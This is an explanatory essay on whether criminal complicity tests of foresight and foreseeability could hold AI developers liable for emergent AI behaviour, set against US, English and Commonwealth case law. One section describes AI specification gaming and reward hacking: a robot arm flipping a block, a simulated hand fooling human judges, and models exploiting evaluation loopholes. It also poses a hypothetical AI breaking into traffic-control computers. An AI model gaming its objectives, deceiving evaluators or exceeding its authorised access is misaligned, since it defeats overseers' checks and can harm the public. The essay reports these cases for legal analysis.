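# Whether foreseeability standards from complicity law can assign responsibility for emergent AI behaviour

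## What do complicity, foreseeability and emergent AI behaviour mean?

Complicity is the part of criminal law that makes one person guilty of a crime someone else carried out. It covers people who supply the gun, drive the car or keep watch. Usually the helper knew which crime was coming and meant to help with it, so courts have little difficulty. Cases are harder when the person who received the help commits a different, worse crime that nobody had planned. Courts in the United States, England and several Commonwealth countries have often decided such cases by asking whether the helper foresaw the further crime, or should have.

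Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. A developer, meaning a company that trains an AI model, sometimes finds its system doing things that nobody programmed or asked for, some of which would be crimes if a person did them. Criminal law already has tests for when a helper is responsible for a partner's unexpected acts. Could the same tests apply to a developer whose system behaves unexpectedly?

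### One burglary, two crimes

Two people agree to burgle a house at night. One keeps watch outside for the police. The other goes in, meets the householder and kills him. The two had never discussed violence, and the lookout learns of the death only afterwards.

The partner is the principal, the person who commits the crime. The lookout is an accomplice, a person who helps or encourages the principal. A court can convict an accomplice of the same crime as the principal. (English judgments mostly use "accessory" or "secondary party".) The lookout has no defence to the burglary. In the UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016), the leading English decision, the judges took it as beyond doubt that someone who keeps guard outside a bank is as guilty of the robbery as the one who goes in with a shotgun. They reasoned that the helper, by assisting, shares in both the physical act and the blame for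 it.

Lawyers call this derivative liability because the lookout's guilt depends on a crime that another person committed. If the partner goes home without breaking in, the lookout is not an accomplice to burglary, though the agreement may still be covered by a separate offence such as conspiracy. The Criminal Bar Association (2016), in its guide to the *Jogee* ruling, explains that jurors must be sure someone committed the principal offence, even if they cannot tell who. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the help made any difference, so the lookout is guilty of burglary even if the street was empty all night.

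Liability therefore depends much on the accomplice's mental state. The legal scholar Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, found it odd that someone who directly causes a death can be guilty of manslaughter through recklessness, and sometimes through negligence, while someone who contributes to another person's crime must normally intend to help with it. He imagined a bedridden employee who gives a known burglar the combination of his employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch him some papers. The employee knows that the burglar may later return and empty the safe, which he does. The employee took a bad risk, but he did not intend to take part in a burglary, so ordinary complicity law does not treat him as an accomplice.

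Kadish found three reasons for the rule. An accomplice's blame should match the principal's. People would find it hard to go about lawful business if they had to worry about what crimes others might commit as a result. And the criminal law is partly individualist, which weighs against making one adult responsible for what another chooses to do. Jurisdictions differ on how strictly they read "intend". California requires a purpose of helping the crime, while Washington State's complicity statute, *Liability for conduct of another*, accepts knowledge that one's conduct will promote it.

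In the terms the Supreme Court of California used in *People v. Smith* (2014), the burglary is the target crime, the one the accomplice meant to help with, and the killing is a "nontarget" crime. A plainer term for the second is "unplanned crime", meaning one that the agreement did not include even conditionally. If the two had agreed that the partner would use a knife on anyone who woke up, the killing would have been part of their plan, even if both hoped for an empty house. The UK Supreme Court counts such conditional intent as intent.

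The example resembles a real case, *R v Spraggett* (1960), which the UK Supreme Court discussed in *Jogee*. Three men burgled a sub-post office. Two went in while the third waited outside, and when the owner appeared, one of the burglars knocked him down. The trial judge told the jury that everyone who had joined in the break-in was liable for any incidental violence. The appeal court quashed the conviction under appeal because the jury should have had to find a preconceived intention to use violence.

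### Foresight and foreseeability

Suppose the lookout saw his partner pocket a knife and thought the partner might use it if somebody woke. The lookout had foresight, which means what the accused actually saw as possible or likely. The test is subjective, so the evidence has to show what this particular lookout thought.

Now suppose that the partner had talked all week about what he would do to anyone who got in his way, but the lookout wasn't paying attention. The lookout did not foresee the killing, but it may still have been foreseeable, because a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen it. The Supreme Court of California applied this objective test in *Smith* and held that what the accomplice himself foresaw did not matter. (California's legislature changed the law for murder in 2018.) The two tests can also give different results in the reverse case, where a nervous lookout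 might dread a killing that no reasonable person would have expected.

LawShelf's *Scope of Accomplice Liability*, a teaching text, illustrates the limits of foreseeability with a getaway driver at an armed bank robbery. If the robber kills a guard who is blocking the door, the driver is liable for the killing because it was a foreseeable result of the robbery. The driver would not be liable for the robber's rape of a bank teller, which was not a foreseeable result of the plan. Courts have found it difficult to decide how closely the foreseen crime has to match the actual one.

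Kadish wrote in 1997 that American courts held an accomplice responsible for further crimes he should have foreseen, while English courts held him responsible for those he did foresee. *Jogee* has since ended the English rule.

### What the lookout had in mind

Criminal lawyers sort states of mind more finely than this. The usual American scheme comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute from the American Law Institute. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Borden v. United States* (2021) lists its four grades in descending order of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. For the householder's death, they would require the following of the lookout.

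- Purpose requires that the death be his conscious object. Perhaps he has a score to settle with the householder, and the burglary is the occasion for it.
- Knowledge requires awareness that a death is practically certain, whether or not he wants one. He would have to know, say, that the householder is at home and that his partner never leaves a witness alive.
- Recklessness requires that he consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The lookout who saw the knife, understood what it might mean and stayed at his post is probably here.
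- Negligence requires only that he should have been aware of such a risk. His failure to notice it must still be a gross departure from reasonable care. This is the lookout who did not take in a week of threats.

Foresight thus corresponds roughly to recklessness, and foreseeability to negligence. But the complicity tests are mostly less demanding than the Code's definitions, which disadvantages the accomplice. The Code requires a substantial risk and a gross departure from the standard, whereas the English courts of the 1990s, on Kadish's reading, usually required only that the accomplice was aware of "some" risk. Kadish thought the American test was no more demanding than the ordinary negligence standard for damages in a civil suit. Under the Code, negligence is an exceptional basis for criminal liability, and an offence that does not specify a mental state requires at least recklessness.

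A killer must generally have been more than negligent to be guilty of murder. In England, he must have intended to kill or cause serious injury. If foreseeability alone is enough to make the lookout an accomplice to murder, he and his partner are convicted of the same crime even though their states of mind were very different.

Many American states also have a felony-murder rule, which makes a killing during certain felonies murder, whatever the defendant's state of mind about the death. A prosecutor might well use the rule against this lookout, but it does not depend on the accomplice tests, so it can be set aside here.

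### Conduct that nobody wrote down

Software used to do what its programmers had written, including their mistakes. For current AI systems, programmers write a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs score well. The model's behaviour results from this training and can be surprising in two ways.

The first is specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as literally specified but in a way its designers did not want. Researchers also call this reward hacking when it happens in training. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward without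 stacking anything.

In training by reward, the designers write a rule that scores each outcome. The system tries actions, largely at random at first, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by high scores become more likely. This repeats, often millions of times. Nothing in the process checks how the system earned its score. Picking up a block and placing it on another is hard to learn, while flipping it over is easy. Both raise the block's bottom face, so the algorithm strengthens the flip, although no line of code specifies flipping. Replacing the written rule with human judges only partly solves this problem. Krakovna and colleagues also described a simulated hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made the judges think it had succeeded. They warned that a better algorithm may find loopholes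 that a weaker one misses.

The same process also produces surprises that designers welcome. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, astonished human experts with a pivotal move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues placed the flipped block and the Go move on one spectrum and said they had no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution. A developer who trains by reward usually hopes for solutions that nobody has thought of.

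Developers first train today's chatbots and software agents to predict text, then train them with rewards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied in the later phase, and that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in the tests meant to evaluate them. Researchers have to measure how often this happens and how well developers can foresee it.

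The second kind of surprise is the emergent capability, an ability that appears in a larger or further trained model without anyone having designed or predicted it. The term comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines it more narrowly as an ability absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. One of its examples is three-digit addition. Small versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 got almost every sum wrong, and increasing their size hardly helped until the 13-billion-parameter version, which did far better than chance. The models were trained to predict text, and addition was not an explicit part of that training.

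Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the main objection, which Schaeffer and colleagues raised in 2023, that the jump may come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a three-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³. If *p* climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.9, the share of correct answers goes from under 1% to about 13% to about 73%. Scoring only whole answers can therefore make a steady improvement on single digits look like a sudden leap.

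Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that a finer measure improved in small models while pass-or-fail scores stayed flat, but it did not let them predict the model size at which the ability would appear. They also saw jumps on classification tasks, which a lack of partial credit cannot explain. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), leaves open whether an ability that grows smoothly on one measure and jumps on another should count as emergent. A foreseeability test does not require an answer to that question, because it depends on whether somebody predicted the ability or reasonably could have.

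Emergent behaviour is anything an AI system does that nobody programmed or asked for. It covers specification gaming and the use of emergent capabilities. One episode can involve both, as when a system games its objective using a skill its developer did not know it had.

### The analogy

Krakovna and colleagues mention a hypothetical that shows where criminal law might apply. A developer trains a system to improve traffic flow and assumes, without thinking, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. A capable enough system could find a hole and break into a city's traffic-control computers to shorten journey times. In most countries, a person who did that would be committing a crime.

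Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, describes generative AI as blurring the line between a tool and a seemingly independent actor. Criminal law traditionally looks to whoever operates a tool. Once the system starts to look like an actor, complicity suggests itself, because complicity is the law's way of connecting one actor to another's crime. The proposed analogy puts the developer where the lookout stood and the AI system where the killer stood. The other parts follow:

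| In the burglary | In the AI case |
|---|---|
| The lookout (accomplice) | The developer |
| The partner who kills (principal) | The AI system, if a machine can be a principal at all |
| The burglary (target crime) | The task the developer trained the system to do |
| The killing (unplanned crime) | The harmful emergent behaviour |
| What the lookout foresaw | What the developer's staff actually saw as possible or likely |
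| What a reasonable person in the lookout's place would have foreseen | What a reasonable developer in the same position would have foreseen |

Under a foresight test, the developer would be liable for the traffic break-in if its staff had realised that the system might do such a thing and had gone ahead anyway. Under a foreseeability test, it would be liable if a reasonable developer would have realised this, whether or not its staff did. Either way, the developer would be convicted of the break-in itself, just as the lookout would be convicted of murder.

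## When do American courts hold an accomplice to a crime nobody planned?

American courts would traditionally convict the lookout of any further crime that was reasonably foreseeable. Lawyers call this the natural and probable consequences rule. California's courts applied it for more than a century before the state's legislature abolished it for murder in 2018. Other states have kept it, narrowed it or rejected it.

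California adopted the rule in *People v. Kauffman* (1907). Seven men set out to blow open a safe at a cemetery, found an armed guard beside it and turned back. On the way home they met a police officer, who died in the gunfight that followed. The defendant had carried the nitroglycerin but had no gun and took no part in the shooting. The court upheld his murder conviction because jurors could find that the plan included protecting one another from arrest on the way there and back. It added that a conspirator is not liable for an act that is "a fresh and independent product of the mind" of one of the others.

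### The five findings

The California Supreme Court's *People v. Prettyman* (1996) set out what a jury has to find. Gaylord Van Camp, a homeless man, was beaten to death as he slept in a courtyard. Debra Bray had given him her wallet for safekeeping the evening before, and prosecutors argued that she then urged her companion, Richard Prettyman, to kill him and get the wallet back. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Bray of murder if it was the natural and probable consequence of some other crime she had encouraged, but never said which crime. They convicted her of first degree murder.

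The Supreme Court held that a judge must name and define the target crime. It listed five things that jurors must find:

1. The accomplice knew of the principal's unlawful purpose.
2. She intended to commit, encourage or facilitate a target crime.
3. By act or advice, she helped or encouraged that crime.
4. The principal committed a different crime.
5. That different crime was a natural and probable consequence of the target crime.

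The first three findings are ordinary complicity, applied to the target crime. The fifth concerns foreseeability, and jurors can make it without deciding what Bray herself expected. The court used the pipe to show why the target crime has to be specific. Jurors could properly call murder a natural and probable consequence if Bray encouraged an assault with the pipe, but not if she encouraged an assault and had no reason to expect a deadly weapon.

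Prosecutors do not have to charge the target crime, and jurors do not have to agree on which crime it was. But each juror must be sure that the accomplice helped with some actual crime, and a general belief that she was doing something wrong is not enough. This makes the rule hard to apply to developers. The developer in the traffic example only wanted to shorten journeys, so a court working through the list would stop before it considered foreseeability.

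### *Luparello* and the objection from unequal mental states

The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Luparello* (1986) shows how broadly a court could read the fifth finding. In May 1981 Terri Cesak, who was pregnant with the child of Thomas Luparello, a chiropractor who was her employer and lover, left him, went back to her husband and moved to another county. Luparello called the police, pestered relatives and friends, and hired two men, Carlos Orduna and Johnny Salmon, for about $200 to help find her. Mark Martin, the best man at her wedding, might have known the address.

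The men met at Luparello's house on May 13. Salmon said they were going to "thump" the person who had the information, and Luparello said he wanted the information at any cost. Orduna carried a sword and Salmon carried nunchakus. They drove to Martin's house that night, but the roommate who was supposed to lure him outside refused. The next evening Orduna and Salmon were back at Luparello's house, armed as before. About two hours after they left, Orduna knocked on Martin's door and asked him to look at a car. Martin stepped out, and someone in or near the car fired six shots and killed him.

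Luparello, who was not there when Martin was killed, argued that the killing made no sense as a way of getting information from him. The court found this appealing but noted that Martin's death could serve as a warning to others who had not helped. It considered a homicide "unquestionably" the natural and probable consequence of sending armed men to question an unwilling source by any means. It upheld Luparello's conviction for first degree murder, with a sentence of 25 years to life plus a year for the firearm.

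Justice Wiener agreed with the result only because decisions of the state's Supreme Court bound him. He assumed that Luparello had been criminally negligent in failing to appreciate how dangerous the plan was. A negligent killing is usually, at most, involuntary manslaughter, but Luparello was guilty of first degree murder because the gunman had killed intentionally while lying in wait.

Wiener then varied the facts about the gunman but kept what Luparello did, knew and wanted the same. If the gunman had not lain in wait, Luparello's crime would drop to second degree murder. If the gunman had been so intoxicated that he lacked the malice murder requires, Luparello's crime would presumably drop to voluntary manslaughter. If the gunman had been insane, Luparello might not be liable for the death at all.

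Wiener also noted that the test had loosened. In 1907 the further crime had to be a "probable and natural" consequence. By 1985 the state's Supreme Court asked only whether it was reasonably foreseeable, a phrase Wiener associated with the expansion of civil liability. Under the older wording he would have argued for Luparello, since death was not the probable result of a plan to beat information out of someone. The change matters for rare events, because a death with a one-in-fifty chance of happening may well be foreseeable even though nobody would call it probable.

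The imbalance extends beyond killings. *Accomplice Liability for Unintentional Crimes* (Rogers, 1998) gives the example of a man who supplies a robber with the plans of a bank's security system. The robber steals a car to get to the bank. Prosecutors must prove that the robber meant to steal the car, but under the rule they can convict the helper of the theft by proving that he should have expected it. The Model Penal Code's drafters thought that it should, if anything, be harder to convict an accomplice than a principal. An accomplice's conduct is usually more ambiguous, so the risk of convicting an innocent person is higher.

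In *Rethinking Accomplice Liability*, Capps discussed two cases with harsher results. In *People v. Machuca* (2014), Rosa Ayon was in a van with fellow gang members when a rival gang member approached, yelling. She and Rene Machuca exchanged words and gang signs with him. Machuca then shot the man dead with a gun that Ayon did not know he had, and a California appeal court upheld her murder conviction. In *People v. Kessler* (1974), from Illinois, Kessler waited in a car while two unarmed companions went into a closed tavern to steal money. They got into a fight, took someone else's gun and committed two attempted murders. Kessler was found guilty of both counts, although attempted murder requires an intent to kill and, at the time of the first, he did not know that his companions had met anyone.

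Capps saw such cases as a reason to abandon derivative liability for accomplices. He argued that a conviction is a public statement of blame and that people deserve blame only for what they themselves do, so courts should judge an accomplice by her own act and her own state of mind. That would be a radical change, and one can accept his complaint about mental states without adopting it.

The majority in *Luparello* replied that an accomplice's state of mind does not have to be identical to the principal's. Intending to help with a crime is an adequate equivalent, it reasoned, because the accomplice has chosen to identify himself with the principal. The judges added that people who plan crimes together are more dangerous than someone acting alone. They also argued that the prospect of answering for foreseeable extra crimes should deter people from joining a plan, or from planning badly, since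 they can avoid that liability by pulling out.

The deterrence argument has some force, because a man who is liable for whatever his armed friends do has a reason to ask about their weapons or stay at home. But the threat of liability has less influence on people who never think about the risk, and they are the ones who can be convicted under a foreseeability test but not under a recklessness test. The danger of groups is a good reason to make conspiracy a separate crime, as California does, but a weaker reason to let an accomplice's degree of guilt depend on whether the gunman lay in wait.

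### California's retreat

The California Supreme Court accepted part of the objection in *People v. Chiu* (2014). Bobby Chiu, a Sacramento high school student, heard about a planned fight outside a pizzeria and asked a classmate whether he wanted to see someone get shot. As many as 25 people fought, and Chiu's friend Rickie Che shot and killed Roberto Treadway. One witness reported hearing Chiu tell Che to grab the gun. Another, who was fighting Chiu at the time, did not hear this, and Chiu denied saying it.

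Prosecutors argued that the jury could convict Chiu of murder if he had either directly encouraged the shooting or helped with an assault or a disturbance of the peace that had murder as its natural and probable consequence. One juror was bothered by the idea of treating an accomplice as if he were the killer. The judge replaced her, and the jury convicted Chiu of first degree murder.

The Supreme Court held that the rule could not support a conviction for first degree premeditated murder. It called premeditation "uniquely subjective and personal" and found the link between the killer's premeditation and the accomplice's fault too weak. It also reasoned that the harm was the same whether or not the killer had premeditated, so the deterrence rationale lost its force. The court kept the rule for second degree murder, which carried 15 years to life instead of 25 years to life. It considered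 that punishment proportionate for someone who helps with a crime that foreseeably leads to a killing. It also said the punishment would deter people from giving such help, but offered no evidence for this.

California's legislature wanted to go further, objecting in a 2017 resolution that the rule led to "greater punishment for lesser culpability". The governor signed Senate Bill 1437 in September 2018, and it took effect the following January. Outside the felony-murder rule, which the bill also narrowed, a person can now be guilty of murder only if he personally acted with malice aforethought, meaning an intent to kill or a conscious disregard for human life. Courts may not attribute malice to someone solely because he took part in a crime.

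In *People v. Gentile* (2020), the California Supreme Court confirmed that the new law also covered second degree murder. Joseph Gentile told police that he had punched a man in a restaurant and that his ex-wife had then beaten the man with a weapon. She testified that she had left before any violence. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether fists were a deadly weapon, and the judge said no. They convicted Gentile of first degree murder but rejected the allegation that he had personally used a deadly weapon. The appeal court therefore thought they had probably convicted him as an accomplice to an assault that led to a death.

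After *Chiu*, Gentile's conviction was reduced to second degree murder. The Supreme Court then held that Senate Bill 1437 barred second degree murder convictions under the rule too. At that time, however, he could benefit from the new law only by petitioning the trial court, not through his direct appeal.

Many other prisoners have petitioned. *Recidivism under felony-murder reform* (Skog and Nosewicz, July 2026) reported that nearly 1,300 people had been resentenced and 82% of them released. The Office of the State Public Defender (2025) had counted 1,202 resentenced by the end of June 2025. *Felony Murder Reform* (Skog and Lacoe, 2025) found that those resentenced had a median age of just over 21 at the time of the offence, and that those released had spent a median of more than 14 years in prison.

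These totals combine natural and probable consequences cases with felony-murder cases. They also include people convicted of attempted murder or manslaughter, who became eligible in 2022 under a second law, Senate Bill 775. The totals do not show how many people were in prison for a killing they merely should have foreseen.

### Conspirators and advance knowledge

Federal courts hold a conspirator responsible for the foreseeable crimes that other members commit in furtherance of the conspiracy. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946). The brothers Walter and Daniel Pinkerton conspired to evade the federal liquor tax. Walter carried out the individual offences. Daniel took no direct part in them, and he was in prison when Walter committed some of them. The Court upheld Daniel's convictions for those offences because Walter had acted in furtherance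 of their agreement. It added that the result might be different for a crime outside the scope of the plan, or one that nobody could reasonably have foreseen as a consequence of the agreement. Later courts turned that reservation into the foreseeability test.

The two rules overlap, and the court in *Luparello* relied on both kinds of reasoning. But conspirators must have made an agreement, though they need not have helped with the particular crime. An accomplice must have helped or encouraged someone, with or without an agreement. Bray's jury, for example, acquitted her of conspiracy but convicted her of murder. *Pinkerton* also requires that the further crime serve the conspiracy. According to the notes to CALCRIM, the state's standard criminal jury instructions, California has no such requirement for accomplices.

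The Supreme Court was stricter about an accomplice's state of mind in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). Justus Rosemond took part in a marijuana deal. One of the buyers ran off with the drugs, and someone on the sellers' side fired a gun. It was unclear who had fired, so prosecutors argued that Rosemond had either fired the gun himself or aided the federal offence of using a gun during a drug crime.

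The Court held that helping with the drug deal was not enough. Rosemond must have known in advance that one of his confederates would be armed, early enough to do something about it, such as walk away. Someone who first learns of a gun when it goes off may have had no realistic chance to withdraw. This test requires actual knowledge, which is more than foreseeability and more than the foresight of a possible crime that English courts accepted until 2016. But in a footnote to *Rosemond*, the Court left open whether the natural and probable consequences rule is valid, because nobody had argued that using a gun was a natural and probable consequence of a simple drug deal.

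### Which states keep the rule

Some states have no such rule, or only part of it. New Mexico's Supreme Court rejected it in *State v. Carrasco* (1997). Nevada's did so in *Sharma v. State* (2002) for crimes of specific intent, meaning crimes defined by a particular purpose. An accomplice to attempted murder in Nevada must therefore have intended a killing. Colorado's Supreme Court observed in 1997 that the legislature had chosen not to extend complicity to crimes that were merely foreseeable.

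Other states keep the rule in different forms. Capps cited several statutes in force in 2023, and Rogers listed others in 1998.

| State | When the accomplice answers for the further crime | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas, Minnesota, Wisconsin | It was committed in pursuit of the target crime and was also a natural or foreseeable consequence of it | Statutes in force in 2023 (Kansas, Wisconsin) or listed in 1998 (Minnesota) |
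| Arizona | It was a natural and probable, or reasonably foreseeable, consequence of the target crime | Statute in force in 2023 |
| Illinois | For dangerous target crimes, it either furthered the common purpose or was a natural or probable consequence of it | Appeal court decision of 2012 |
| Maine | It was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the accomplice's conduct | Statute listed in 1998 |
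| Delaware | It was a foreseeable consequence of the target crime | State Supreme Court decision of 1996 |
| California | It was reasonably foreseeable, but the rule no longer supports a murder conviction | Case law, as limited by Senate Bill 1437 |

The Illinois version is the broadest. Courts there can hold an accomplice to a dangerous crime liable for a further crime, even an unforeseeable one, if it furthered the group's purpose.

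### The Model Penal Code and the ship's boiler

The Model Penal Code omits the rule that accomplices are liable for foreseeable crimes they did not plan. Under section 2.06(3), a person is an accomplice only if he acts with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. An early draft would also have covered people who knowingly helped, but the American Law Institute rejected that provision. If the principal commits a wholly different crime, the accomplice is generally not liable for it.

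Section 2.06(4) makes an exception for crimes defined by a result, such as homicide. An accomplice can be guilty of such a crime without intending the result. Prosecutors must prove that he was an accomplice in the conduct that caused the result, which means that he intended to promote that conduct. They must also prove that he had the state of mind toward the result that the crime requires, which is recklessness about the death for reckless manslaughter and negligence for negligent homicide.

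Rogers used two driving cases to find the limits of this approach. In one, a passenger late for an appointment demands that the driver speed, and the driver is going too fast to avoid a fatal collision. Rogers thought it right to convict both passenger and driver of negligent homicide, because the passenger wanted the conduct that caused the death. In the other, a car owner gives his keys to a man he knows is drunk, who falls asleep at the wheel and kills a pedestrian. The owner meant to help the man drive, but it is much less clear that he meant to help him fall asleep and lose control. Rogers worried that courts stretched complicity in such cases just to punish the owner.

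She also considered an accomplice who gives a principal the victim's address and tells him to "rough up" the victim, but the principal kills the victim. The accomplice is guilty of murder under the natural and probable consequences rule if the killing was foreseeable, while under the Code he is guilty of the degree of homicide that fits his own state of mind. Luparello might therefore have faced a charge of manslaughter instead of murder under the Code, provided the court treated the shooting as part of the violence he had asked for.

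By 1998 at least 25 jurisdictions had adopted the Code's general section on accomplices. Some states that based their codes on it, including Alabama, Missouri and Oregon, had left out subsection (4).

Rhode Island's Supreme Court had reached a similar position long before the Code, in *State v. McVay* (1926). The boiler of a passenger steamer exploded and killed many people on board. Prosecutors charged the captain and the engineer with manslaughter through criminal negligence. They charged a third man, Kelley, as an accessory, alleging that he had directed the other two to run the ship although he knew the boiler was unsafe. Kelley objected that nobody can be an accessory beforehand to a killing that nobody intended. The court allowed the charge to go ahead because the decision to run the ship with a dangerous boiler was deliberate, even though the deaths were unintended, and Kelley had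 allegedly urged that decision.

A developer's position is more like Kelley's than Luparello's. Running a passenger steamer is lawful, nobody wanted the explosion, and the case against Kelley depended on what he knew about a machine when he told others to operate it. Prosecutors can use this kind of liability even when there was no burglary or planned beating.

It has limits, though. The captain and engineer were people who could be guilty of manslaughter themselves. Section 2.06(4) also covers only crimes defined by their results. Rogers pointed out that it would not cover the stolen car in the bank robbery example, because theft is defined by the act of taking. A break-in at a city's traffic-control computers would probably fall outside it too, because the usual offence is the unauthorised access itself. If the break-in caused a fatal crash, a homicide charge would at least fit the subsection's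 terms.

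## Why did England give up the foresight rule that Australia and Hong Kong kept?

From the 1980s until 2016, English courts used a foresight test where American courts used foreseeability. If the lookout realised that his partner might deliberately kill someone and stayed at his post anyway, he was guilty of murder when the partner did so, even if he had hoped nobody would get hurt. The UK's highest court abandoned this rule in February 2016. Later that year, the highest courts of Australia and Hong Kong considered the UK court's reasons and kept the rule.

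The three courts disagreed about whether foreseeing a crime and carrying on is enough to make someone guilty of it. This bears directly on AI developers, who may well foresee that a system could do something criminal and release it anyway.

### How foresight became enough

The rule comes from *Chan Wing-Siu v The Queen* (1985), a decision of the Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Hong Kong. Three men with knives went to a flat used by a prostitute, where her husband was usually present. Prosecutors said they meant to rob him, while the men said he owed one of them money. The husband died of stab wounds, and his wife was slashed across the head. The trial judge told the jurors that each man was guilty of murder if he had contemplated that one of the others might use a knife to cause serious injury. The jury convicted all three, and they argued on appeal that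 a man should be guilty only if he had thought such an attack more likely than not.

The Privy Council disagreed. Sir Robin Cooke, who gave its judgment, held that an accomplice is liable for acts of a type that he "foresees but does not necessarily intend". He said the principle depended on contemplation or, "putting the same idea in other words, authorisation". He argued on policy grounds that someone who joins a crime knowing that his partners carry potentially murderous weapons should not escape liability because he was optimistic that they would not use them.

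Contemplation, however, is different from authorisation. As late as 1989, the English Court of Appeal required at least a tacit understanding between the parties that they would use serious violence if necessary. In 1990, the law professor J. C. Smith pointed out in a case commentary that a person can foresee what a partner will do without authorising it, and that *Chan Wing-Siu* had made foresight enough for liability. The Court of Appeal accepted the correction. Justice Gageler, dissenting in the High Court of Australia's *Miller v The Queen* (2016), dated the real change in the law to Smith's commentary.

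The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, confirmed the rule in *R v Powell* and *R v English* (1997), with an exception for cases where the killer did something fundamentally different from what the accomplice had foreseen. The judges admitted it was odd that a killer is guilty of murder only if he intends death or serious injury, whereas his accomplice had only to realise that the killer might act with that intention. Lord Steyn answered that intent would be close to impossible to prove in most group cases and that joint crimes easily escalate. Lord Hutton saw force in the argument that the accomplice to a bank robbery has time to think beforehand, while the robber who meets a guard has to decide on the spot. Lord Mustill would have preferred a lesser form of guilt for someone who foresaw a killing but had not agreed to it, but he went along with the others for the sake of clarity.

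### *Jogee* and *Ruddock*

Ameen Jogee and Mohammed Hirsi spent the evening of 9 June 2011 in Leicester drinking and taking drugs. They went several times to the house of Naomi Reid, whose partner, Fyfe, came home during the night. They were there again after 2 a.m., when Hirsi took a knife from the kitchen and confronted Fyfe in the hallway. Jogee was outside, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting at Hirsi to do something to Fyfe. At one point he leaned in through the doorway and said he wanted to smash the bottle over Fyfe's head, but he was too far away. Hirsi fatally stabbed Fyfe. The jury convicted Jogee of murder after the judge told them he was guilty if he had encouraged the attack and realised that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm.

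The court heard his appeal together with one from Jamaica. Prosecutors there said Shirley Ruddock and another man had robbed a taxi driver of his car. According to a police officer, Ruddock admitted tying the driver's hands and feet but said the other man had cut the driver's throat. Ruddock's trial judge had told the jury that "common intention" included going ahead while knowing of a real possibility that the other man had a particular intention.

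The UK Supreme Court concluded that *Chan Wing-Siu* was a mistake, partly because the judges in 1985 had misread or overlooked earlier cases. In *R v Collison* (1831), two men went out at night to steal apples, and one of them attacked a watchman with a bludgeon. The judge told the jury to acquit the other thief of the violence unless the pair had set out with a common purpose of resisting capture by extreme force. In *R v Smith* (1963), one of a group of men in a pub brawl stabbed the barman with a knife that Smith knew he carried. Smith was convicted of manslaughter, and the appeal court praised a jury direction that only someone who intended serious harm could be guilty of murder. The House of Lords later cited this case in support of the foresight rule.

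History alone would not have justified overturning a rule that two of the highest courts had endorsed. The judges also found that the rule conflicted with the rest of criminal law, which ordinarily treats foresight as evidence from which a jury may infer intent. Parliament had taken the same approach in the Serious Crime Act 2007, which created a separate offence of intentionally encouraging or assisting a crime. Under the act, a person does not intend to help merely because help was a foreseeable consequence of what he did. Yet under *Chan Wing-Siu*, foresight could make the same person guilty of the full crime if somebody went on to commit it.

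The policy arguments did not persuade them either. They saw no objective evidence that the law before 1985 had failed to protect the public. Lord Hutton's point about time to think suited a planned robbery, but many defendants are young people drawn into bar fights who must decide quickly whether to help their friends. The gunman, too, had earlier chosen to carry a gun.

Since *Jogee*, prosecutors have had to prove that the accomplice intended to assist or encourage the crime, and intended the principal to act with whatever state of mind the crime requires. A conditional intention, such as a plan to shoot only if someone resists, is enough. For an unplanned crime, jurors can ask whether the accomplice expressly or tacitly agreed to a plan that included going that far if the occasion arose. What he foresaw is evidence, and may be strong evidence, but jurors can still find that he foresaw the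 crime and did not intend to help with it.

Suppose the lookout knew his partner was carrying a knife and had a temper, begged him to leave the knife behind, and kept watch anyway. Before 2016, jurors had to convict the lookout of murder if they were sure he realised his partner might use the knife to kill. Now they may well acquit him of murder, though they would probably still convict him of another offence.

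### Manslaughter and the supervening event

In England, a person who takes part in a violent attack without intending to help cause death or serious harm is guilty of manslaughter if the attack escalates into a killing. So is a person who helps with any other unlawful act that causes a death, if it meets the objective test that all sober and reasonable people would have realised it carried a risk of some harm. English law thus still uses foreseeability against accomplices to a killing, but for a lesser crime and with more room in sentencing, since a life sentence is mandatory for murder and only the maximum for manslaughter.

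*R v Reid* (1976) shows how far this reaches. Three men rang the doorbell of an army colonel in the early hours, and one of them shot him as soon as he opened the door. The jury rejected Reid's claim that he had gone along as an innocent spectator, but accepted that he might not have intended death or serious injury. The appeal court upheld his manslaughter conviction because people who go out with deadly weapons, even if only to frighten someone, always risk escalation.

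An accomplice also escapes manslaughter if the death resulted from an overwhelming supervening act that nobody in his position could have contemplated and that relegates his own part to history. The phrase goes back to *R v Anderson and Morris* (1966), in which one man produced a knife during an attack and killed the victim. The appeal court quashed the manslaughter conviction of the other man, Morris, who did not know about the knife. The judges in *Jogee* thought the appeal court had perhaps taken a charitable view of the facts.

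The fallback usually wouldn't cover a developer, because it requires an unlawful act, such as an assault or a burglary, and training or releasing an AI model is normally lawful.

Jogee himself fell into this category. The Supreme Court called the argument for a complete acquittal "hopeless", because he had at least joined a violent confrontation in which a man died. At a retrial in September 2016, the jury acquitted him of murder and convicted him of manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to 12 years.

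### What changed afterwards

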